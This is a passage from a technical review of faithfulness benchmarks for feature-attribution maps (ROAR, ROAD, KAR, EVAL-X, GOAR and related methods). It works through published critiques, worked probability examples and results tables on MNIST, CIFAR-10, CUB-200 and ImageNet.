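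The mismatch existed before ROAD, since Hooker and colleagues' average-colour fill differed from their black reference image. Cai and colleagues raise the objection in their discussion of earlier work and did not test ROAD, so it isn't clear how much the mismatch matters in practice.

Their own solution, which uses the reference input as the fill value, has the opposite weakness. A constant reference makes the mask easy to find, so a benchmark that uses one can't both match the fill to the reference and hide the mask. On MNIST, networks retrained on only the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reached 98.99% accuracy, against 99.04% for the original network on intact digits. Cai and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the maps are good, but a mask whose shape reveals the digit could produce the same accuracy even if it covered irrelevant pixels.

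### Explanations that encode the prediction

Ordinary attribution maps leak the class by accident, but some methods can learn to leak it because their training rewards it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train one network, the selector, to pick out the important features of any input in a single pass. Two of them, L2X and INVASE, train the selector together with a predictor, a second network that classifies the input from the selected features alone.

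On MNIST, L2X selected a single pixel per image and classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had the whole image, so it could classify the digit itself and then choose a pixel whose position encoded the answer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than enough positions to encode ten digits, and the predictor learned the code during training. Jethani and colleagues proved that one selected feature is always enough to encode the class this way when the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

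A network retrained on the masked images could learn the same code, so Jethani and colleagues consider ROAR unsuitable for such explanations. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains a single evaluator on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether each feature stays. These random masks are unrelated to the class, so the evaluator has no code to learn. It then classifies inputs that contain only the features an explanation selected. EVAL-X leaves the mask visible, whereas ROAD makes it hard to find in the image.

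The accuracy of the L2X explanations fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, close to guessing. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, the paper's own method, also trains its predictor on random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays labelled as showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

These drops could also come from poor predictions by the evaluator. Coin flips keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, so its training almost never included an image with only one pixel, and its predictions for such images may be poor. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator may fall short of the ideal in practice, but they compared theirs with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results. For L2X on MNIST, the evaluator's quality hardly matters, because no evaluator that ignores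 the code could identify a digit from a single pixel.

### Ways around EVAL-X

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports that two simple schemes for encoding the label can achieve optimal EVAL-X scores on text. Training the evaluator on random masks doesn't prevent this, because individual words are associated with particular labels. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explanation method can use "not great" to infer that the review is negative, then select "terrible" instead because it is more strongly associated with bad reviews. The evaluator will then predict a negative review, although "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

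Hsia and colleagues also show that a visible mask makes it possible to inflate scores in tests without retraining. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a full review, the selected words alone or the review without them. The program passes full reviews to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations for them stay the same. For altered reviews, it returns whatever confidence gives the best score. Comprehensiveness, one such score, is the drop in confidence when the selected words are missing. For explanations made of random words, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65. The best of the three real attribution methods scored 0.38 without the wrapper.

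Puli and colleagues define the leak in general terms. An explanation encodes if the method's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. Their example is a method that explains a diagnosis by selecting the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows which one the method selected can infer the diagnosis.

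They then prove that ROAR can give its best possible score to an encoding explanation. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The explanation selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. It never selects c, although c determines whether a or b predicts the label. When c = 1, ROAR deletes a and leaves b and c, which carry no information about the label, so a retrained model is right 50% of the time. The same happens when c = 0. No explanation can push the retrained model's accuracy below 50%, so this one gets the best possible score even though it omits c.

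Selecting both c and the relevant coin would also reduce accuracy to 50%, so ROAR can't distinguish the explanation that reveals c from the one that hides it. If an explanation may contain only one feature, the one that hides c scores better. Deleting c alone leaves a and b, and a model that guesses their shared value when they agree is right 70% of the time overall. A fill like ROAD's wouldn't help, because c stays in the data and the mask adds no information beyond c.

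EVAL-X does somewhat better. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Their proof concerns a score based on exact probabilities, so it need not conflict with the results of Hsia and colleagues, who tested a benchmark that uses a trained evaluator's accuracy and a related ranking measure. The proof also requires that explanations can be any size. With a limit of one feature, EVAL-X gives the higher score to the explanation that hides c, because the selected coin matches the label 90% of the time and c alone is no better than guessing.

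Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which builds on a direct measure of how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond their values. They prove that it scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. It also detected encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

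## Scores that improve when the attribution map is blurred

Blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR score, even though the blur doesn't use the model the map is supposed to explain. Song and colleagues showed this on three image datasets and concluded that a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map holds more information about the model. They first posted the argument in 2023, and the figures here come from their June 2026 revision.

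### Why a blur can't add information

The conclusion depends on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A result computed only from some data can't hold more information about where the data came from than the data does. A photocopy of a letter, for instance, can't reveal more about the writer than the letter does.

For attribution maps, let X be the image and A the map. Let Z stand for everything on the model's side that could change the map, namely the trained network and the choice of attribution method. Let k be any alteration that uses only the map, and perhaps some random numbers. Then

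$$I(Z;\,k(A)\mid X)\;\le\; I(Z;\,A\mid X)$$

Both sides refer to a given image, because a map depends on the image as well as the network. The Sobel ranking, for example, depends only on the image, so for a given image it contains no information about Z.

Song and colleagues then construct a case in which altering the map erases all its information about the model and still improves its ROAR score. The data have two features, X₁ and X₂, both fair coin flips, and the label equals X₁. A third coin flip, Z, decides which feature the map marks as important. The map is (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2, so it contains 1 bit of information about Z.

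At 50% removal, ROAR deletes one feature. If Z = 1, it deletes X₁, and the retrained model can only guess from X₂, with 50% accuracy. If Z = 2, it deletes X₂, and the retrained model can predict the label from X₁ every time. The average accuracy is 75%.

The alteration replaces the first score with the sum of both scores, and the second with that sum minus a small number, say 0.1. The sum is always 3, so the altered map is always (3, 2.9) and contains no information about Z. ROAR now deletes X₁ every time and accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score than before.

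The alteration improves the score because it happens to rank the useful feature first. An equally blind alteration that gave (2.9, 3) would always delete X₂ and raise accuracy to 100%. So the example proves that a blind alteration can improve the score, but not that this happens on photographs.

### Random rectangles against random pixels

Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, which a blind alteration can exploit. Song and colleagues showed the effect of this resemblance with two control rankings on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One removes random single pixels and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy in per cent after retraining.

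| Pixels removed | Random single pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither control uses the model, but their scores differ by almost 57 points. When half the pixels are removed at random, the chance that all eight neighbours of a missing pixel are also missing is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, so nearly every missing pixel has a surviving one next to it. Inside a large removed rectangle, almost no pixel has a surviving neighbour. At 90% removal, a rectangle with the photograph's proportions leaves only strips along the edges, which total about 5% of the width and 5% of the height and seldom contain much of the bird.

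Song and colleagues started these networks from weights trained on ImageNet to speed up training on CUB-200. Hooker and colleagues started from random weights, so the accuracies in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Blurred maps on three datasets

Song and colleagues next applied two kinds of blur to attribution maps before ranking the pixels. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel replaced each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. Max-pooling replaced each score with the highest one in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. They tested both on nine kinds of map, mostly with squared scores, for each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200. Removing 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels gave 81 comparisons for each blur. Each accuracy is an average of five runs.

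The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling improved it in 74. Under ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels by interpolation, the counts were 78 and 76. Interpolation doesn't remove the advantage of a compact mask, because it can reconstruct an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but not the middle of a large gap.

These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a fall in accuracy of a tenth of a point counts as much as a fall of twenty. Song and colleagues report that some differences are small and that the largest gains were on CUB-200. The comparisons are also not independent, because the three removal levels use the same maps. Chance would still be a very unlikely explanation if only the 27 combinations of map and dataset were independent. But the counts don't show whether blurring would change which method ranks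 first.

The second piece of evidence comes from unblurred maps. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a binary mask, this is the number of places where a removed pixel touches a kept one. Four removed pixels have 8 such contacts if they form a 2-by-2 square and 16 if they are isolated, so a lower total variation means a more compact mask.

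Methods with lower total variation had lower accuracy after retraining, and the relation was close to linear. R-squared, the share of the variance in accuracy that a fitted straight line accounts for, was 0.82 to 0.85 on CIFAR-10, 0.90 to 0.95 on SVHN and 0.90 to 0.92 on CUB-200. However, each line is fitted to only one point per method, and smoothness may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. If a network recognises birds by their bodies, a faithful map will mark the body, which is a compact region, so the map would be smooth because it is faithful.

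Grad-CAM was the exception, as blurring its maps gave inconclusive results on every dataset and at every level. Song and colleagues point out that these maps start as a coarse grid, so a further blur hardly changes them. The exception therefore fits their explanation, as well as the gain that Zhang and colleagues saw when they smoothed their InputIBA maps.

Song and colleagues recommend that nobody rank attribution methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they don't advise against using either benchmark. They also recommend that authors report the total variation of the maps next to the accuracies. They limit their claim to images, where neighbouring features are strongly related, and leave open whether it holds for text and graphs.

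### When a blurred map is the better guide

The data processing inequality concerns how much information a map holds, but two maps with the same amount of information can differ in how well they rank pixels. Suppose a fixed, reversible scheme moves every score in a map to a new position. The scrambled map holds exactly as much information about the model as before, but deleting its top pixels would reduce accuracy only about as much as deleting random ones, so its ROAR score would rightly be worse.

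Blurring a noisy attribution map can improve its score. Suppose a model relies on the first three pixels in a strip of seven, and the map scores the pixels 5, 1, 4, 0, 0, 2 and 0. Deleting the top three removes the first, third and sixth pixels. Averaging each score with its immediate neighbours gives about 3.0, 3.3, 1.7, 1.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, so the top three are now the pixels the model relies on. The blur uses no information about the model. It helps here because the important pixels lie close together, as they often do in photographs.

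The inequality allows a blurred map to score better than the raw one. Song and colleagues note that it does not rank the images altered with the two maps, because neither image is derived from the other. The mask from the blurred map may therefore match the evidence the model uses better than the mask from the raw map does.

There is some evidence that blurring attribution maps improves their scores in real networks. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A map that spread its score evenly would get 25%. Smoothing significantly improved the results of some methods, though the benefit differed between network architectures. In the earlier version of the study, *Towards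 Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the methods that improved were Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. The test only checks whether the score falls in the right quarter of the picture, so it supports using blurred maps to identify regions but not single pixels.

Better localisation can't fully explain the ROAR gains, though. Song and colleagues list ten maps in their set-up, two of which (random pixels and the Sobel filter) don't depend on the model. Their counts cover nine maps, so at least one of these two is included. The Gaussian filter failed to improve the ROAR score in only five of all 81 comparisons, so it improved that map's score in at least four of its nine comparisons. Blurring can't make a map that doesn't depend on the model a better guide to it, so in those cases the gain came from the shape of the mask.

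### What this means for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were by far the best methods in the ROAR results on ImageNet. The data processing inequality does not limit them, because they compute fifteen new gradients from the network for every image instead of processing a single map. They may well contain more information about the model than one gradient does, but their ROAR scores are weak evidence of this.

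Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, and Song and colleagues' rectangles show how much a compact mask can achieve on its own. The rectangle's lead over random pixels on CUB-200 grew steeply as more of the image was removed, much like SmoothGrad-Squared's lead on ImageNet. This comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ. But a compact mask can easily beat both controls in the original benchmark, which remove scattered pixels and thin edges.

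A fairer control would remove random blobs with the same total variation as the map under test. If SmoothGrad-Squared still scored much better, the difference would have to come from where its blobs lie. I think location probably explains part of its lead, since a random rectangle often covers background, but we can't tell from the published comparisons how much.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, offers a more favorable explanation for methods of this type: averaging over noisy copies may focus a map on the features that best separate the classes. Plain SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies but did worse than random on photographs, so averaging alone can't be enough. The survey also finds that occlusion generally ranks high in ROAR and ROAD tests on gridded earth-science data, including satellite images. Occlusion scores whole blocks of neighboring values,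 so a bias in the tests toward compact masks would raise its ranking.

### GOAR and the choice of coordinates

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that ROAR depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Park, Seo and colleagues first presented this objection at a workshop in 2023. Junghoon Seo also co-wrote the paper on blurring, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

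If two images with different labels differ by 3 in one pixel and by 4 in another, ROAR has to delete both pixels to make the images the same. If the axes are rotated so that one points straight from one image to the other, the images differ by 5 on that axis and by 0 on the other, and a single deletion is enough. The rotation changes the ROAR curve without changing the data or the classifier.

Park and colleagues also argue that ROAR can't distinguish good scores from bad ones among pixels that all matter. In their example, the two classes differ by (1, 2, ε) across three pixels, where ε is too small to detect. One map scores the pixels (1, 2, 0), which matches the true difference, and another scores them (2, 1, 0). Accuracy falls only after the first two pixels are both removed, so the two maps get the same ROAR result.

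This second argument holds only if any difference above ε is enough for perfect classification. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel breaks the tie. With the correct map, ROAR deletes the second pixel first, which leaves a difference of 1, and the best classifier is right about 69% of the time. With the wrong map, the remaining difference is 2, and the best classifier is right about 84% of the time. ROAR then ranks the correct map higher.

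GOAR avoids pixel coordinates by treating the attribution map as a direction, in four steps:

1. Compute the map v for each image, scaled to a chosen strength.
2. Subtract it from the image, which moves the whole image a certain distance against the direction of the map.
3. Add a little random noise and remove it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This is meant to return the shifted image to the range of natural images.
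4. Retrain on the results and count every example that a retrained model has misclassified at this strength or any lower one.

The cumulative count is needed because a shift can go too far. If one class sits at −1 and the other at +1, a shift of 1 puts both at 0, where no model can separate them. A shift of 2 swaps them, and a retrained model separates them perfectly again. But chance errors also accumulate, so a model that made independent errors on 10% of examples at each of five strengths would have a cumulative count of 41%. Park and colleagues include a comparison with a random direction, which only partly guards against this.

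Without the diffusion model in step 3, every attribution method scored below the random direction on GOAR, because the subtracted map left a trace that the retrained network could use to learn the class. Gradient maps of the retrained networks showed grid-like patterns that were absent from the original network's maps.

### What GOAR found

The first test used 64 pixels, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a noise variance of 0.3. Park and colleagues mixed the true gradient with increasing amounts of random noise. GOAR gave better scores to directions closer to the true gradient, while the ROAR and ROAD curves were the same for all of them. But every pixel in these data is equally important, and any one alone allows about 97% accuracy. No order of deletion is better than another, so identical curves are the correct result for a benchmark that evaluates rankings.

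A second test used OpenXAI, which takes known answers from an interpretable model such as logistic regression and compares attribution maps with them in six ways. Across three datasets, this gives 18 correlations with the known answers for GOAR and 18 for ROAR. GOAR's correlations were all positive, from 0.15 to 1.00, and ROAR's were all negative, from −0.37 to −0.92.

Those are poor results for ROAR, but the test suits GOAR. The natural answer for a logistic regression is the model's weights, which are also the gradient of its score before the final conversion to a probability, so the plain gradient matches the answer by construction. GOAR shifts the data along the map, which favours directions to which the model is most sensitive. ROAR was also at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues removed the features with the highest signed scores, which left features with strongly negative weights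 in the data.

On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, ROAR and ROAD gave six attribution methods nearly the same scores, all worse than random. GOAR separated the methods clearly and ranked the gradient and SmoothGrad first, as it did on three small tabular datasets. Nobody knows the correct order on these datasets, so clear separation doesn't prove that the ranking is right. The six methods did not include Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which have done best under ROAR.

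Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is legitimate if the aim is to rank individual pixels. Most people read a heatmap as such a ranking, so the objection about coordinates matters mainly to those who use the map as a direction.

### Generative fills are hard to control

The stronger the shift in GOAR, the noisier the image from which its diffusion model starts, and the more of the picture the model redraws. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the redrawing and not from the map. Park and colleagues also warn that the model may fail to remove unnatural changes that vary slowly across the image. A blurred map produces such changes, so it could leave a trace that a retrained network can use. Smooth maps would then get worse GOAR scores, the reverse of the bias in ROAR. Their experiments did not include blurred maps.

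Generative fills remove evidence well. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that classifiers recognised photographs about three times as well when the main object was greyed out or blurred as when a generative model had painted over it. But the content the model adds is a problem, as with the markings that Rong and colleagues saw appear on a dog.

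*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) also objects that a perfect fill would hide the mask but add information about the class. The data processing inequality partly answers this, because a fixed fill model that sees only the kept pixels and the mask can't add information about the class beyond what they contain. But it can make that information easier to use, for instance by drawing the rest of a bird from a visible beak, and a retrained network with limited ability would then score higher than it should.

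*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill in the removed parts of an image. The generator can't draw some finely distinguished classes, so the metric leaves them out. When more than half the image is missing, the generator often adds another object, so removal stops at 50%. It also fills in isolated pixels poorly, so the metric reduces every map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels before choosing what to remove. This makes the comparison between coarse and fine maps fairer, but discards any detail smaller than a patch.

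## Whether retraining measures the model or the data

Remove-and-retrain computes attribution maps from one network and measures accuracy on another. The retrained network has the same architecture, but it starts from new random weights and trains on altered images, so it may learn from features that the original did not use. A perfectly faithful map can therefore score badly. For example, if the original network recognizes a cat only by the stripes on its flank, a map that marks only those stripes is faithful, but the retrained network may still recognize the cat by other features after the stripes are removed. A better fill value or a fairer control ranking can't solve this, because accuracy would still be measured on a different network.

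Hooker and colleagues concede the point but argue that if accuracy falls more steeply than it does under random removal, that is still evidence about the original network.

If the original network ignored every pixel that an attribution map removes, it would give the same answers on the altered images, with the same accuracy. The retrained network could in principle arrive at the same weights, so its accuracy needn't fall either. If accuracy clearly falls after retraining, and the cause isn't a worse training run, the original network must have used at least some of the removed pixels.

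Ranking methods requires more than that. By the same argument, the drop in accuracy after random removal shows that the network used something in a random nine tenths of the image, which was already clear. On ImageNet, removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients lowered accuracy by 52 points more than random removal did. This shows that those pixels carried information about the class that the remaining tenth couldn't replace, but not that the original network relied on them more heavily. When accuracy holds up, the new network may have found a substitute for the removed pixels, so the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps could describe the original network correctly despite their poor ROAR scores.

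### Importance to a model and importance in the data

Statisticians were refitting models to measure importance before ROAR existed. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), Lei and colleagues asked how to judge a variable's importance without assuming that the fitted model is correct. Their answer, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is to fit a model, drop one variable from the data, fit the model again and measure how much worse the new fit predicts fresh cases. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes this for any loss function ℓ, a measure of prediction error:

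$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}),\,Y) - \ell(\mu(X),\,Y)\big]$$

Here μ is the prediction rule that uses all the variables, and μ₋ⱼ is the rule refitted without variable j.

Lei and colleagues tried LOCO on simulated data with 200 observations and 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, which gave non-zero weights to those five variables and 12 irrelevant ones. The LOCO intervals for the five lay well above zero, and those for the other 12 hovered around zero. This result is right about the data but wrong about the fitted lasso, which did use the 12 irrelevant variables.

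ROAR resembles LOCO, which drops one variable at a time, but ROAR deletes many features at once and a different set in each image. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that LOCO misses what a group of correlated variables contributes together. If a table lists each applicant's income twice, dropping either column changes nothing, so LOCO gives both a score of zero. ROAR can detect the pair's contribution if the attribution map ranks both columns near the top.

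*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) draws a related distinction between two uses of the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. Some researchers use it to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, refitting the regression on different subsets of them. Others use it to divide one prediction of a given model among the features of one input. An attribution map does the latter, but ROAR evaluates it by refitting the model.

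*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same choice between model and data arises inside the attribution method. The Shapley value credits a feature with the average change in the model's output when that feature joins the features already known. Computing it requires an output when only some features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that are likely given the known ones.

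Suppose a model returns the first of two features and doesn't use the second. Both features average 0 and vary equally, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional version gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0. In the observational version, knowing only that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, so the second feature gets 0.8 if it is added first and 0 if it is added last. Its score is the average, 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the first feature. The second feature therefore gets 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

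Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional scores gave body mass index no importance. The observational scores gave it some, because it is correlated with the variables in the model. Chen and colleagues think observational scores could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after its designers have excluded it.

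Two further experiments show when each version is useful. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each version's scores, and set up to ten of them to the average, in ranked order. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk far more. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional score, so no order could have lowered the risk more. If they had refitted the regression after each change, correlated features could have made up for the altered ones.

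The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The interventional scores, which were true to the lasso, missed more of the 40 genes than the observational scores did. When Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, the interventional scores recovered more of the 40 than they had with the lasso.

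The elastic net result helps show how serious the objection to ROAR is. If a network spreads its reliance over all the redundant features, a faithful map also shows where the information in the data is, and retraining does little harm. If the network behaves like the lasso, ROAR penalises the faithful map. Hooker and colleagues assume that deep networks don't behave like the lasso, but did not test this on photographs.

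For most uses, Chen and colleagues prefer explanations that are true to the model. American credit law, for example, requires lenders to state their principal reasons for turning someone down. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that these reasons must reflect the actual basis of the lender's decision. It doesn't matter what another model could have learned from the same applications. Their framework for comparing faithfulness tests covers only tests of a fixed model, so they exclude ROAR, which changes the model.

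Tests that keep the model fixed can still disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common ones, which check how well the scores predict changes in the output, whether the selected features alone support the prediction, and how far the prediction weakens without those features. Any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### How evidence against a class survives removal

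Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR implicitly assumes that deleting the features a good map ranks highest should leave almost no information about the class. Underfitting, redundancy and what they call the sign issue can each break this assumption. The sign issue is that features with negative scores rank last, so they remain after deletion.

Suppose grass appears in 30 of 100 photographs of dogs and 90 of 100 photographs of cows, so 25% of the photographs with grass show a dog. In the cow photographs, grass is evidence for the predicted class, so the map ranks it high and ROAR deletes it. In the dog photographs, grass is evidence against the predicted class, so it gets a negative score and stays. After the deletion, grass appears in 30 dog photographs and no cow photographs, so its presence identifies a dog with certainty.

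The effect on accuracy is easy to work out if a retrained model can see nothing but the grass:

| Photographs | Dogs with grass | Cows with grass | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30 | 90 | 80% |
| Grass deleted by signed score | 30 | 0 | 65% |
| Grass deleted at random from nine in ten | 3 | 9 | 53% |
| Grass deleted by absolute score | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The signed ranking does worse than the random one, as the basic methods did on ImageNet, even though the map gives grass the correct sign in every photograph. The example assumes that the original network classifies all 200 photographs correctly using other evidence, so each map explains the right class.

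Cai and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If a feature helps to recognise one class but is more useful for recognising another, then after removal by signed score it carries more information about the first class than before.

The theorem doesn't cover the grass example as it stands because, with only two classes, grass is exactly as useful for identifying cows as for identifying dogs. Removal lowers the mutual information between grass and the class from 0.30 to 0.17 bits. If we add eight more classes of 100 photographs each, none with grass, removal raises the information that grass gives about whether a photograph shows a dog from 0.02 to 0.11 bits, as the theorem predicts. The proof uses an approximation at one step, but the rise is certain whenever the feature is at least as common in the class as in all the other classes taken together. Here grass appears in 30% of the dog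 photographs and 10% of the others.

However, the retrained network is limited by the information about which of the ten classes a photograph belongs to, and for grass that information falls from 0.39 to 0.11 bits. So the theorem doesn't prove that removal by signed score makes the images easier to classify. The theorem matters for the comparison with a ranking by absolute score, which would have deleted the grass everywhere and left no information.

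The second theorem explains how part of the object itself can get a negative attribution score. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A feature can raise the raw score of the correct class and still lower its probability if it raises the scores of other classes more. Suppose three classes have equal raw scores for a handwritten 7 without its long stroke, so each has a probability of 33%. Adding the stroke raises the score for 7 by 0.5 and the score for 1 by 2, and leaves the third unchanged. The probability of 7 falls to about 16%, so a map that explains the probability gives the stroke a negative attribution score.

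In one of Cai and colleagues' MNIST images, the pixels with negative scores in a 7 do form a 1, and in another, the ones in a 9 form a 4. A negative score on the object therefore doesn't prove that the map is bad. The theorem applies to maps of the probability, and a map of the raw score would give the stroke a positive value.

They present their first theorem as a generalisation of "information swapping", a problem that Lundberg and colleagues raised in 2020 for tasks with two classes. The theorem's definition excludes two classes, so it is better read as a companion result. The preprint by Lundberg and colleagues, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), had already omitted measures based on retraining because, "while informative, these can produce misleading results in certain situations". It compares attribution methods on 21 measures, using three ways of hiding features from a fixed model.

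The sign issue also affects keep-and-retrain (KAR), which Cai and colleagues recommend instead, and there it works in the map's favour. In the two-class example, KAR keeps the grass in the 90 cow photographs and deletes it from the dog photographs, so grass now appears only with cows. This raises the best possible accuracy to 95%, from the 80% that grass allowed on the intact photographs. The increase arises because the map's choice of what to keep reveals the original network's prediction.

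### ROAR and KAR on the same small datasets

Cai and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNet on STL10. They removed 90% of the pixels and retrained five times for each combination of test and method. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset (accuracy on intact images) | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
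|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.04) | ROAR, lower is better | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST | KAR, higher is better | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (94.43) | ROAR, lower is better | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAR, higher is better | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10 (80.91) | ROAR, lower is better | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10 | KAR, higher is better | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

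Every method does worse than random under ROAR, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, and every method does better than random under KAR. On MNIST, a network given only the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks lowest still reaches 97.02% accuracy. These pixels are informative, which could reflect the sign issue, redundancy, or a mask whose shape reveals the digit. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

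Ranking by absolute score should partly separate the effect of negative scores from that of redundancy, because it removes strongly negative pixels but does nothing about redundancy. Cai and colleagues illustrate one case in which full retraining after deletion by absolute Integrated Gradients scores gave an accuracy 6% below that of random removal. This agrees with the slight gain over random that Hooker and colleagues saw when they squared the basic scores.

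The appendix tabulates absolute ranking only for a variant that saves computation by retraining just the network's final layer. On MNIST, accuracy after 90% removal was 32.87% for random removal, 22.07% for the gradient, 23.05% for SmoothGrad and 11.35% for Integrated Gradients. Since 11.35% is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, the layer had probably learned to predict "1" for every image. On STL10, the three methods lowered accuracy by one to two points more than random removal did. On CIFAR-10 none of them beat random removal, which left 19.12%, while the methods left between 19.65% and 20.30%. Ignoring the sign therefore reverses the result on two of the three datasets, at least in this variant.

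Cai and colleagues argue for KAR partly on the grounds that Integrated Gradients ranks first on all three datasets. This argument is circular, and it overstates the CIFAR-10 result. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are tied there, since the 0.41-point lead is smaller than either standard deviation (1.10 and 0.59).

Cai and colleagues' interpretation of their results on larger networks shows the circularity. On ImageNet they used only the variants that need less computation, and Integrated Gradients was close to random for Swin-T, a vision transformer. Accuracy was 47.98% after removing the top half of the pixels by absolute score, against 45.39% after random removal. They blamed the attribution method for this result. One of their explanations is that effects can cancel along the straight path from the reference input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the gradient is zero all the way from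 (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. This is a real weakness of Integrated Gradients. But a poor result for the same method under ROAR had counted against the benchmark, and the accuracies alone cannot show which interpretation is right in either case.

Cai and colleagues also suggest comparing the two tests, since a good method should have higher accuracy under KAR than under ROAR. This is the DiffROAR metric of Shah and colleagues, applied to signed scores. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, by 2.0 points on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL10. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. On that dataset, however, SmoothGrad has the largest margin (8.0 points), followed by the gradient (5.5) and then Integrated Gradients, which ranks first under KAR alone.

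### Networks that classify from a twentieth of the pixels

A high KAR accuracy means that the kept pixels are enough for some network to recognise the class. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) show that 5% of the pixels can be enough. For each CIFAR-10 image, they masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until 5% were left. A ResNet-18 that scored 95.17% on intact images scored 94.76% on these masked images. Four people classified a sample of the masked images correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown whole images.

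Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remaining 5% of the pixels, which is KAR at 5% with their selection procedure in place of an attribution map. The new ResNet-18s reached 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as with whole images. Training on a random 5% of the pixels gave 51.27%. On ImageNet, they used a faster version of the procedure to select 10% of the pixels. An Inception v3 network trained on those pixels reached 71.4%, about six points less than one trained on whole images.

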